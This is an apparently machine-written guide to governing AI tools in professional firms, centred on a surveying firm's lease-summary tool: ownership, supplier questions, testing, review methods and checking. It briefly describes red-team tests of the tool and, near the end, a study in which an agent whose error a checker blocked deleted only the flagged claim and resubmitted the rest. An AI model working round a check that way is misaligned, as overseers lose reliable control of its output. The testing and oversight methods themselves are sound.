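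Some hospitals put specific staff in charge of AI. In *Evaluation and Monitoring*, an "AI champion" reviews rejected outputs with the department head. At a large hospital in Hebei, China, a dedicated laboratory brings together staff who develop AI tools, study them clinically and put them into use, but specialists still make the final treatment decisions. However, Tian (2026) reports in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* that the hospital temporarily suspended one AI-supported service because it was unclear who could decide on updates to the model.

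### Independent validation in banks

Large banks commonly have specialists who validate the statistical models behind lending and other decisions. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and the standing to bring about changes.

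The regulators don't insist on a separate validation department. They care more about how rigorous the validation is, although they warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. Internal audit would judge whether the validation was rigorous, but would not normally repeat it. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank whose staff use a language model to draft credit memos must therefore choose its own controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced plans to request information on how banks use these systems. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

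Expertise, independence and standing are good criteria for choosing someone to check a lease tool. A property adviser's compliance officer is independent of the lease team but may not notice a missing break condition. The firm's best lease surveyor would notice, but she recommended the tool, so she isn't independent. A newly qualified surveyor from another office might notice too, but the partners may not listen to him. A partner in the valuation team who knows leases and doesn't use the tool would be a better choice.

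### Should a practitioner lead?

Practitioners know how the work is done in practice. Software manufacturers told HSSIB that hospitals should find out how staff actually prescribe and give medicines, which may differ from the written policy. A surveyor knows which lease terms her clients act on, while an IT manager would have to ask her. Practitioners are also well placed to see errors first. *Evaluation and Monitoring* gives the example of administrative staff who notice an authorisation tool starting to produce unusual patterns of refusals. Because practitioners have a professional duty to answer for the work, they have a strong reason to care whether the tool is any good.

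Practitioners also have reasons to overlook problems. A surveyor with a fee target earns no fees for the hours she spends testing, and she may hesitate to suspend a tool that is helping her team through a busy month. The NHS researchers see a similar tension between careful assurance and the requirement to raise productivity by 2% a year.

The practitioner may also lack the skills to assess the tool. She may, for example, decide that it is safe after checking 30 drafts and finding no material error, even though a tool that makes a material error in 4% of drafts has a 29% chance of producing 30 in a row without one. Knowledge of the rules can also be patchy. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, describe well-intentioned clinicians who introduce technology without understanding the safety requirements or their legal responsibilities. They base this on their own clinical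 and commercial work rather than a survey, but the NHS researchers also found poor understanding of the safety standards.

The lead may have too little time, as many clinical safety officers do. She may also end up evaluating a tool she recommended, so that a bad result reflects on her own judgement.

Firms can deal with most of these objections without taking the lead away from practitioners:

- To reduce the conflict with billing, the firm can count oversight hours towards the surveyor's fee target and have her report to a partner whose pay doesn't depend on the lease team.
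- To make up for weak statistics, it can ask an analyst to choose the sample size and calculate the results, while the surveyor decides what counts as a material error. A firm without an analyst can hire one for a few days.
- To make time for the work, it can write the hours into her job and choose someone senior enough to be heard but with room in her week.
- To stop her marking her own work, it can have a partner outside the team approve the tool and check her decisions.

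Putting IT or compliance in charge would reduce the conflict over fees, but neither could easily tell a harmless omission from a serious one. There is little direct evidence on which arrangement works best. The FRC found that none of the six audit firms formally measured how their tools affected audit quality, and the NHS survey counted safety documents rather than harm to patients. The argument for practitioners is strongest when the main risk is in the content of the output, as with lease summaries, but a technical lead makes more sense if the main risk is a leak of client data.

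### What the lead practitioner needs

The adviser makes a senior lease surveyor the tool owner. It gives her half a day a week for the work and cuts her fee target by a tenth. She will need more time while testing the tool for approval, and the firm should agree to the extra time in advance. Otherwise she will do the tests in the evening or skip some.

She also needs access to the logs, which should record the original lease, the tool's draft, the tool's version, the reviewer's changes and the review time. A surveyor who sees only her own ten drafts a week can't tell that a colleague is approving his in under a minute each. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* describes a dashboard that radiologists helped to design for monitoring AI tools that read scans. The dashboard showed that clinicians at one site were accepting the tools' outputs with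 too little scrutiny. The article gives no figures for this finding, and its author runs the company that built the dashboard.

The owner must be able to reach someone at the supplier who can answer technical questions. Hospital staff told HSSIB that some suppliers refused to share documents before signing a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. After an upgrade, a supplier might send a note of the changes instead of an updated safety case. Hospitals often had little leverage once they had bought the software.

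NHS guidance confirms that hospitals in England have a right to request the supplier's safety case report, but the adviser has that right only if its lawyer negotiates it. The contract should name a technical contact, set a deadline for replies and require notice before the supplier changes the model. It should also state who is responsible for the firm's own settings, since several manufacturers told HSSIB that a hospital takes on the risk once it has configured the software.

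The owner needs authority to suspend the tool without asking anyone. The adviser handles about 20 drafts a day, so if each takes an extra hour to write by hand, an unnecessary two-day suspension adds 40 hours of work. Missing one break condition would be worse, because it could cost a client years of rent. The firm should therefore make it easy to stop the tool and require a second person's approval to restart it.

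### Who takes each decision

Tian argues that organisations work out much of their governance while using a tool, because some problems appear only then. But a firm can foresee that someone will have to approve updates. The adviser could divide six decisions as follows, with a valuation partner who doesn't use the tool as the "outside partner".

| Decision | Who decides | Who advises first | Who must know afterwards |
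|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool for a use case | Outside partner, on the tool owner's proposal | IT on tests and security; lawyer on contracts and client terms | Compliance, to complete the register |
| Restrict its use | Tool owner; outside partner must agree to lift the restriction | Surveyors who found the problem | All users, IT and compliance |
| Change the model, settings or instructions | Tool owner, or outside partner if the change goes beyond the approval | IT on the effects; lawyer if data use or terms change | All users and compliance |
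| Suspend it | Tool owner, or any partner if she is away | Nobody | All users, IT, compliance and the supplier, the same day |
| Disclose an error to a client | Partner responsible for that client | Surveyor on the consequences; lawyer on duties and insurance | Tool owner and compliance |
| Withdraw it | Outside partner, on the tool owner's recommendation | IT on replacing it and keeping records; lawyer on ending the contract | All users and compliance |

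The tool owner doesn't decide whether to tell a client about an error, because she may be tempted to play it down. The partner responsible for the client may be tempted too, so the lawyer should see every case. In a firm of three surveyors, one can own the tool and another can act as the outside partner, with legal and technical help from contractors. If all three use the tool, someone from outside the firm should check their work from time to time.

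### A disagreement over break clauses

On a Tuesday, the adviser's surveyors find three draft lease summaries that omit the conditions on a tenant's break right. The firm has to deliver 60 summaries to a client on Friday, and 40 of the leases contain break rights. The tool owner wants to suspend the tool. The IT manager says it is running as built. The compliance officer says the process worked because the surveyors caught all three errors. The client's partner is worried about the Friday deadline.

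The IT manager may be right, but that doesn't make the summaries good enough to use. The compliance officer's point is more relevant, because the reviews did protect those three clients. However, the records would look the same if the tool had made five such errors and the surveyors had missed two.

Because of the partner's concern, the owner decides to restrict the tool. Suspending it would mean writing all 60 summaries by hand. Surveyors will write the break clause section themselves for the 40 leases and use the tool for everything else. This takes half an hour per lease, or two hours for each of the ten surveyors, so the firm can still meet the deadline. The IT manager thinks she is overreacting, but she doesn't need his agreement. She also asks two surveyors to check the break clauses in summaries that clients have already received.

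On Wednesday, the supplier tells the IT manager that it replaced the underlying model ten days earlier. The lawyer finds that the contract requires notice only of changes to "features", and the supplier hadn't counted a new model as one. She starts negotiating a broader clause. The owner tests the new version on leases whose break conditions the firm already knows. The restriction stays in place until the outside partner has seen the results and agreed to lift it.

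## Approving a tool for a defined use

The tool owner could test the changed lease tool quickly because the adviser already had a set of leases with known answers, built months earlier when it was deciding whether to approve the tool. The adviser had defined the use, compared the alternatives, questioned the supplier, tested the tool on past work, run a pilot and written down the limits before it decided. The steps that take the least work come first, so if a supplier won't say where it stores clients' leases, the adviser can stop before spending hundreds of hours on testing.

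### Defining the use

The owner first described the use as "summarising property documents". That would have covered planning permissions and service charge budgets as well as leases, and a test on leases is weak evidence of how well a tool reads a budget. Her final version was "drafting a summary of one commercial lease in England or Wales, from a complete typed copy and any later deeds, for a surveyor to check against the lease before it goes to the client". This excludes Scottish leases, which come under different law, and rules out sending a draft straight to a client.

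Research on legal AI supports the narrow wording. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines legal tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents before answering. It notes that the rate of fabrication can vary substantially with the type of legal question. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed the published tests and found no general rating of legal AI that a firm could use, only snapshots of particular tools on particular tasks. In one test, law professors compared AI answers with those of other professors. In another, models checked citations in briefs that contained planted errors. New tests are also slow to appear, and the tools change quickly in the meantime.

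The FRC accepts that a firm can count some certification work towards several approvals if the tools and uses are similar. If the adviser later wants summaries of licences to occupy, it can reuse its check of the supplier's data security, but it will need new test documents.

### Comparing the alternatives

Before a surveying firm uses an AI system that will have a material impact on its service, it must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands require the assessment to consider at least:

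- the surveying services the firm provides
- the nature of the task
- other tools that could do it
- any available information on environmental impact
- any available information on the impact on stakeholders
- data risks
- the risk of wrong or biased output, and the consequences

The firm can write this once for each service, as a standing policy that it reviews periodically.

The adviser's alternatives were to keep writing summaries by hand, to give junior staff a form to fill in, or to buy a rival tool. To compare them properly, it needed to know how often its handwritten summaries were wrong. Like most firms, it did not know this at first, but it found out while preparing the test.

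The Financial Reporting Council reviewed six large audit firms and found that all required a formal business case before anyone bought or developed software. Most kept a central list of available tools, which teams were expected to check before asking for another. One firm said it might run pilots with several suppliers before choosing one.

### Questioning the supplier

RICS requires detailed enquiries before a firm buys the system. The firm must put its questions in writing, follow them up if necessary, record and assess the answers, and keep a record of how far anyone has tested the tool in practice. At a minimum, it must ask about:

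- the system's environmental impact
- the stakeholders involved in developing it
- compliance with data and confidentiality laws
- permissions for any data or content about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability

None of these questions covers how often the tool is wrong, so the adviser added its own. It asked what the error rate was on commercial leases, what kind of leases the supplier had tested, and what the supplier had counted as an error. It also asked which documents the tool handled badly, whether the supplier kept the leases, and how much notice the supplier gave of changes. The supplier promised notice of changes to "features", and nobody asked whether that included a new model.

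Asking a supplier for numbers helps a buyer check its marketing claims. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes the legal research service Westlaw as promising "comprehensive reports" on the laws of all 50 US states from a single search. A buyer cannot check "comprehensive" without knowing how many relevant laws the tool missed in a test. *Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests that hospitals ask for a model card, a standard summary of a tool's intended patients, known limitations and performance for different groups; a supplier that cannot fill one in has probably not done the tests.

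Suppliers often leave questions unanswered. RICS doesn't forbid the purchase in that case, but the firm must work out what risks the missing information creates and enter them in its risk register.

Testing can fill some of the gaps in what a supplier discloses. If the supplier won't describe its training data, the adviser can still test how the tool performs on English leases. But testing can't show whether the supplier keeps the leases afterwards, or whether it will pay if the tool causes a loss. The adviser should make sure the contract settles both points, or choose another tool.

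### The two RICS registers

The first register lists the AI systems. For each one with a material impact on the service, the firm must record its name, purpose, date of first use and the date when the firm will next review whether the system is still appropriate.

The risk register must cover bias, erroneous outputs, gaps in the information about a system and its training data, and what happens to data the firm enters. The firm describes each risk, estimates its likelihood and impact, sets out a plan to manage it, states how much of it the firm is willing to accept, rates it red, amber or green (or similar), and keeps the record of progress up to date. The people who make decisions about the firm's AI must review the register at least quarterly.

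The adviser's supplier answered every RICS question except the one about training data. The entry reads: "Supplier has not described its training data, which may include few English leases. Likelihood medium, impact high. We accept this risk only if the tool passes a test on our own leases. Test due in August. Amber."

### When a hospital's results differ from the supplier's

The best-known case of a local test contradicting a supplier's claims comes from American hospitals. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

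In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's own figure was roughly 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model. It had failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and Epic disputed the study.

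Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not very clinically meaningful. Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside test results from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did about as well as Epic said in one place and worse than guessing in another.

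Epic released a better model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. This time the results supported the supplier's figure of 0.83 to 0.86.

The hospitals still needed their own tests. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. At these settings, 74% to 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis, which a hospital would want to know before deciding who should respond to the alerts. All four hospital systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so a hospital that skips this step can't assume it will get the same results.

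UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real legal sources before answering. Suppliers have since changed their products, so those rates are out of date, and a law firm choosing a tool today has to test the current version on its own questions.

### Building the test set

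The FRC recommends testing a tool on the work it will normally do, on edge cases, on varied cases and on problems the firm already suspects. Variety matters because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly.

To test the tool on normal work, the adviser drew 200 typed leases at random from those it had summarised by hand in the previous two years. It then picked 60 more, of which 20 had handwritten amendments. The owner had already excluded such leases from the use case but wanted to know whether she was being too cautious. Another 20 concerned unusual properties such as pubs, petrol stations and sites for phone masts. The last 20 had conditions attached to the tenant's break right, because surveyors who had tried the tool at a demonstration suspected that it skipped these conditions. RICS's confidentiality rules also cover tests, so the adviser needed consent before uploading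 private information from an old lease.

The firm chose 60 of the leases because they were difficult, so it needs to score them separately from the other 200. Combining the two groups would exaggerate the error rate on everyday work.

Next, the surveyors wrote an answer key for each lease. They worked from the lease and its deeds rather than the old summary, in case the summary was wrong, and found material errors in the summaries for three of the 200 ordinary files. The firm now had three past clients to contact. It also had the missing error rate for its existing method, about 1.5% of finished summaries.

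*Evaluation and Monitoring* also recommends red-teaming for language models, in which experts try to make the tool fail. The owner removed the last five pages of one lease and put two different rents in another to see whether the tool would flag each problem or write a confident summary anyway. The FRC's example of a contract review tool includes a similar test, which uses intentionally ambiguous contracts to check whether the tool refers them to a person.

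### Why one correct answer is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by repeatedly asking 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

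The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across the repeats and the variants, the same five averaged only 85.8%. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once in every group, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception, so the 85.8% doesn't predict how accurate lease summaries will be. But the gap between the single-try and every-time scores is a good reason not to trust a single run.

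Suppose the lease tool drops the condition from a particular break clause one time in ten. A single run has a 90% chance of looking fine, and four runs have a 66% chance of all looking fine. Running 20 leases with the same weakness four times each, however, would almost certainly expose it. The adviser therefore ran each of the 60 difficult leases four times. It ran each ordinary lease once, as would happen in practice, to measure the error rate in the drafts that surveyors would receive.

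### Marking the drafts

The firm set its marking criteria before it ran the tool. Otherwise, surveyors who liked the tool might have dismissed a missing rent review date as trivial after seeing the results. The criteria listed 25 facts that every summary had to get right if the lease contained them, including the rent, the expiry date and any conditions on a break right. They also specified which mistakes about each fact were material.

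*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar method to summaries of sworn testimony, and concentrates on omissions and unsupported claims. A marker has to check the draft against the answer key to find omissions, and then check each statement in the draft against the lease to find unsupported claims.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* distinguishes the share of answers that contain a fabrication from the number of fabricated claims in each answer. The adviser counts faulty drafts when deciding whether to approve the tool, since one missed break date can cost a client money. It counts individual mistakes to find out which clauses the tool handles badly.

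Two surveyors marked every draft without seeing each other's marks, and a third settled their disagreements. A second marker is useful because experts can judge the same work differently. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, report that two physicians rating the same AI output commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Surveyors will probably agree on whether a draft gives the right rent, which anyone can look up in the lease, but less often on whether a vague description of a repairing duty could mislead a client. If they disagree often, the criteria need rewriting.

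Another language model could do some of the marking. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, consider this essential for large-scale tests. They warn that AI markers tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model, and that experts must first check the AI's marks against their own. The adviser can use its surveyors' marks for that check, and may then let a model from a different family do the first marking when it repeats the test.

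The exercise took about 350 hours, at half an hour for each answer key and a quarter of an hour for each marking. If the tool saves an hour on each of 5,000 summaries a year, the firm recovers that time in three and a half weeks. A firm of three surveyors might be able to test only 50 leases, which is too few to justify lighter reviews even if the result is clean.

These were the adviser's results:

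| Leases | Number | Runs of each | Leases with a material error in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 8 |
| Handwritten amendments | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Unusual properties | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional break rights | 20 | 4 | 3 |

Eight in 200 is 4%, although with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

The repeated runs helped the owner decide how to handle the difficult leases. Of the nine handwritten leases that went wrong, seven did so in all four runs. She could predict those failures, so she kept handwritten leases excluded. The three leases with faulty break conditions each went wrong in only one of the four runs. She couldn't predict which drafts would be affected, and excluding every lease with break rights would have made the tool hardly worth having, because so many of the firm's leases contain them. Instead, she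 required surveyors to read the break clause in the lease itself every time.

### Piloting alongside the existing method

Because old files are tidier than live ones, *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends a period of silent running, in which the tool works on real cases but decision-makers don't see its output. According to the FRC, audit teams that try out a tool before full certification often also carry out the old procedure in full, and some of the firms in its 2025 review started with lower-risk audits.

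The adviser ran its pilot for four weeks on 40 new leases. One surveyor wrote each summary by hand without seeing the AI draft, and the client received the handwritten version. A second surveyor then compared the two. Forty leases are too few to measure a 4% error rate, but the pilot revealed a problem that could not have been found in the test on old files. In five cases, nobody had uploaded a later deed that changed the lease. The old files contained all such deeds because surveyors had collected them by the time they finished the job. With new instructions, the deeds often arrived days after the lease.

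Testing a tool silently, with its output hidden from staff, is easier before they come to depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run Epic's old and new sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts to care for patients.

### Writing down the limits

By this stage the adviser knew a good deal about what its tool couldn't do. The Financial Reporting Council found that only two of the six audit firms explicitly stated a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in the certification templates they used to approve tools. The others said they passed this information on through training and guidance where relevant.

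Training material is a sensible place to warn users about a tool's limits, but the people who approve the tool may never read it. If the document they sign leaves out those limits, they may approve a wider use than anyone has tested. The omission also makes it harder to tell later whether staff have gone beyond the approval.

The review also found that some templates had no instruction for users to check that the data they entered was complete and accurate, the same weakness as the adviser's missing deeds. Some firms had no formal written policy for parts of the process, and some older tools had never gone through it. When the FRC gathered its evidence in 2024, the firms were still planning how to adapt certification to AI, and they may well have improved since.

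The templates shared many useful headings, including the intended users, the data a tool needs, the tests carried out, the training available and the people involved in the approval. The adviser's record borrows several of them and adds the dates that RICS requires.

| Item | Approval record for the lease-summary tool |
|---|---|
| Use case | Drafting a summary of one commercial lease in England or Wales, from a complete typed copy and any later deeds, for a surveyor to check against the lease before it goes to the client |
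| Users | The ten surveyors in the lease team, after training |
| Reason for using AI | Saves about an hour per summary compared with drafting by hand |
| Excluded | Leases with handwritten amendments; Scottish leases; all other documents |
| Version tested | The model in use in August 2026; the supplier gives no version number |
| Supplier's answers | Complete except for training data; amber on the risk register |
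| Test result | Material errors in 8 of 200 ordinary drafts (4%), or about 200 faulty drafts a year |
| Known weakness | Occasionally omits the conditions on a break right, without any visible pattern |
| Pilot result | Later deeds missing from 5 of 40 uploads |
| Conditions of use | Surveyor confirms consent and lists all deeds before uploading; surveyor reads the break clause in the lease; firm tests its reviewers within three months |
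| Tool owner | Senior lease surveyor |
| Approved by | Valuation partner, who does not use the tool |
| First used | 5 October 2026 |
| Next review | 5 April 2027, or sooner if the tool or its use changes |

### Deciding whether 4% is acceptable

Neither RICS nor the FRC sets a maximum error rate. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that clinicians and developers agree on a threshold for each application, based on its risks, rather than use a universal one.

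The right accuracy threshold depends heavily on what happens to the output next. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the firm doesn't insist on perfect accuracy because an auditor also reads the minutes. The firm would tolerate fewer errors if the auditor read only the summary. In the contract review example, nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract, so the firm relies much more on the test results.

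Before running the tool, the adviser decided that AI-drafted summaries, once reviewed by surveyors, had to contain no more material errors than handwritten ones. At the handwritten error rate of 1.5%, 75 of 5,000 summaries would contain a material error. The tool produces about 200 faulty drafts in the same number, so the surveyors must catch at least 125 of them, or 63%. If the tool's true error rate is 8%, they must catch 81%.

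When the valuation partner came to sign the record, nobody at the firm knew what share of the faulty drafts the surveyors would catch. She could have refused approval until they found out, and she should have if the tool had recommended drug doses. But a surveyor would still check every draft against the lease, and the handwritten summaries weren't perfect either. She approved the tool for six months on the condition that the firm test the surveyors. If they catch fewer than 63% of the faulty drafts, the lease team will go back to writing summaries by hand until the firm finds a better way to check the tool's drafts.

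## Deciding how each output is reviewed

The valuation partner approved the lease tool on the understanding that a surveyor would check every draft against the lease, but that didn't settle how thorough the check should be. The surveyor could read the whole lease and write her own summary before looking at the tool's, or she could check only the rent and the expiry date before signing. Writing a summary by hand takes about 90 minutes, so the tool saves the promised hour only if a review takes no more than 30 minutes.

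### The four kinds of safeguard

The FRC lists four ways a firm can guard against faulty output: designing the system well, testing it before approval, training staff and setting rules for its use, and having people review what it produces. The adviser's tool puts a clause number beside each statement, which is a design safeguard. The firm has also tested the tool on 260 leases, barred its use on leases with handwritten amendments, and told surveyors to check each draft.

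The FRC thinks some activity of each kind may suit every tool, but more of one can justify less of another. *From Process to Evidence* quotes a similar view from the American Bar Association, that a lawyer may verify a tool's results less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on them.

Some gaps can't be offset this way. The later deeds were missing from the adviser's pilot, and somebody had to ask for them because no test score would have made up for their absence.

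The FRC sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't say how good a test result must be before a firm may review less. Two firms could buy the same tool, choose opposite levels of review and both cite the guidance in support. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group with members from eight audit firms helped to develop the guidance. This is consistent with Ian Pay's complaint that it assumes firms have specialists, which small firms don't.

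To decide sensibly how to review an AI tool's output, a firm needs to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Even a large firm may lack this evidence. According to *From Process to Evidence*, the published tests of legal AI cover only how often the tools fail.

### An auditor who still reads the minutes

The FRC gives the example of an imaginary audit firm that uses a tool to summarise a company's board minutes. Auditors read minutes for signs of where the accounts might be wrong, such as directors discussing a lawsuit or a customer who may not pay.

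The tool first splits the minutes into numbered passages so that it can cite them. It summarises each meeting separately, then looks across all the meetings for themes that emerge only over the whole year, and merges the results. In the prompts, specialists instruct the model to cite a passage for everything and to include a matter if in doubt. The firm tests the tool on companies of different sizes and sectors, and warns auditors during training that the summaries sound confident even when they are wrong.

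The auditor still has to read the minutes, and must reread the cited passages more closely if the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their view of the risks. The tool helps by directing the auditor's attention and perhaps finding a connection they would have missed. The firm considered building a more complex system that might have let auditors skip the minutes, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and judged it more efficient to have auditors read them.

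This is a sensible choice, because board minutes are fairly short and an omission in the summary is hard to notice any other way. But an auditor who starts with the summary may read the minutes looking for what it mentions and miss the one line about the lawsuit. Reading the minutes first would avoid this, but the summary would then be less help in focusing the auditor's reading. The FRC suggests a similar precaution for AI-generated lists of audit risks, where a reviewer can identify the risks independently and then compare them with the AI's list.

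With the guidance's contract review tool, the imaginary firm can also compensate for mistakes by lowering the risk score at which the tool selects a contract, so that auditors test more contracts. The adviser cannot do this, because its summaries go straight to clients once a surveyor has signed them.

### Setting the depth of review

A single summary contains parts that deserve different amounts of attention. The adviser's tool owner took the 25 facts on the firm's marking list and asked four questions about each:

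1. What could the client lose if this is wrong? A missed break condition could cost years of rent, while a wrong postal address for the landlord usually costs a returned letter.
2. How long does it take to check? The rent takes a minute. Deciding whether the summary describes a tenant's repairing duties fairly may take ten.
3. How did the tool do on this fact in the firm's tests? The answer may differ greatly between facts in the same draft.
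4. Will anyone find the error before it does harm? A buyer's solicitor will normally read the lease before the purchase, but a tenant who serves notice on the strength of the summary may find out only when the landlord rejects it.

The firm should first consider how much harm an error could cause. If an error could cause a large, irreversible loss, the surveyor reads the lease itself, however well the tool did in tests. She also checks anything that takes only a minute to verify. The firm can consider a lighter check where the tool has tested well and an error would be minor or easy to correct. It should be cautious about relying on the solicitor to catch errors, because the solicitor may be relying on the surveyor.

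A tool that copies well may still calculate badly. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of financial document task. All four copied fixed fields, such as a fund's management fee, without error. Overall accuracy fell to 80% when they had to check a closing balance against a list of transactions, mostly because one model scored 32%, while the others scored between 92% and 99%. In a lease, the expiry date is usually stated, but the last day for serving a break notice often has to be calculated, so it deserves a closer check.

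*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that checking is worthwhile if the tool's error rate is higher than the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time needed to fix it later instead of now. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix now and ten hours to fix later, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below that threshold, a firm would need to check 352 consecutive drafts and find no errors. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that reviewers search at a steady rate, but the adviser's 4% is well above 0.85%.

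### Four ways to check a draft

The owner compared four methods. The times are her estimates for a lease of average length.

| Method | Surveyor's time per draft | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-performance: the surveyor writes her own summary, then compares | 100 minutes | Omissions, as well as wrong statements | Documents nobody uploaded; clauses that she and the tool both misread |
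| Source-by-source checking: she compares each statement with the clause it cites | 25 minutes | Invented terms, wrong figures, distortions | Anything the draft leaves out |
| Exception review: she checks only what the tool marks as uncertain | 10 minutes | Faults the tool has flagged | Confident mistakes |
| Automated checks: software tests the draft before she sees it | 1 minute to read the results | Impossible dates, empty fields, quotations that aren't in the lease | Plausible misreadings |

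Full re-performance takes longer than doing the work without the tool, so the firm keeps it for testing. Source-by-source checking is quick because the surveyor knows where to look, but it won't reveal omissions. *From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is a serious problem in legal research, where the missing case could be anywhere. But a lease has a limited length, and the firm knows which 25 facts it wants from it, so the surveyor can look for each one even when the draft doesn't mention it. This adds about five minutes and brings the review to 30 minutes. She could still miss an unusual term that isn't on the list.

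Exception review offers the largest potential saving. Ahuja calculated how much output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1% of items. The reviewer would have to inspect all of it if the tool gave no indication of its confidence, but only 49% if the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence in each item. With the latter tool, errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

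These results are less encouraging for lease summaries than they look. If 1% of items were wrong and the errors were independent, about 22% of summaries with 25 facts would contain at least one error. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence also predicted errors barely better than guessing (AUC 0.52). The adviser therefore decided against exception review.

### Confirming that a source says what the draft claims

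*Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a 2025 shipping dispute in a New York federal court, shows how a check can seem careful but be incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) reproduces the explanation that lawyers from a ten-lawyer firm gave the judge. The lead lawyer had used an AI program to outline a legal argument on short notice, and the outline cited cases and quoted from them. The lawyer confirmed in LexisNexis, a legal database, that the cases were real and relevant, but didn't compare the quotations with the judgments. The document then went through more than eleven rounds of revision in a week, but nobody noticed that two of the quotations were fictitious.

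The firm now requires its lawyers to check every citation and quotation against an official source and to certify that they have done so. The judge noted that the firm had accepted responsibility and introduced new procedures, and took no further action.

Even a real source may not support the argument it is cited for. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers over briefs that contained invented cases and false quotations. One brief also cited a real case as authority on whether translation errors damage an asylum seeker's credibility, but that case was about a late request to reopen proceedings. The judges thought such inaccuracies might be more dangerous than invented cases in the long run because they are harder to spot. The court expects lawyers to read every authority they cite.

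A surveyor has to check just as thoroughly. If the draft cites clause 8 for a right to end the lease in 2028, she should confirm that clause 8 exists, that it contains a break right, that the right belongs to the tenant and has no conditions the draft omits, and that no later deed has changed it. She can't confirm all of this just by clicking the citation and seeing the words "break clause".

### What automated checks add

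Simple rule-based checks take little effort and are worth having. A program can calculate the length of a lease from its start and end dates and compare it with the stated term. This would have caught the error in the Chongqing lease, which had a stated term of five years but dates that spanned six. A program can also search the lease for every quotation in the draft. Language models tested as checkers in 2026 had more mixed results.

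Having a model check its own work seems to help little. Ahuja had the models reread their drafts against the source and correct them. This took 2.3 times as long as drafting alone and did not detectably improve accuracy. The share that a reviewer would have to inspect fell slightly, from 49% to 44%, but the errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 configurations.

Having a second AI model check an agent's work can reduce errors more than fixed rules do. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents 48 invented cases, most of them in two versions, one with a misleading document added. The agents had to record, for example, whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Fixed rules, such as a check that a cited report was current, reduced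 this to 16.7%, although chance could explain that drop. Adding a second model to check each entry before the agent saved it lowered the rate to 13.2%.

That reduction of about a third is useful but far from enough to replace a radiologist. About two-thirds of the entries that the combined checks blocked were correct. When the checks blocked a real error, the run still ended with a serious error 24% of the time, in some cases because the agent deleted only the offending claim and resubmitted the rest. A more powerful checker did no better with the two agents the researchers tried it on.

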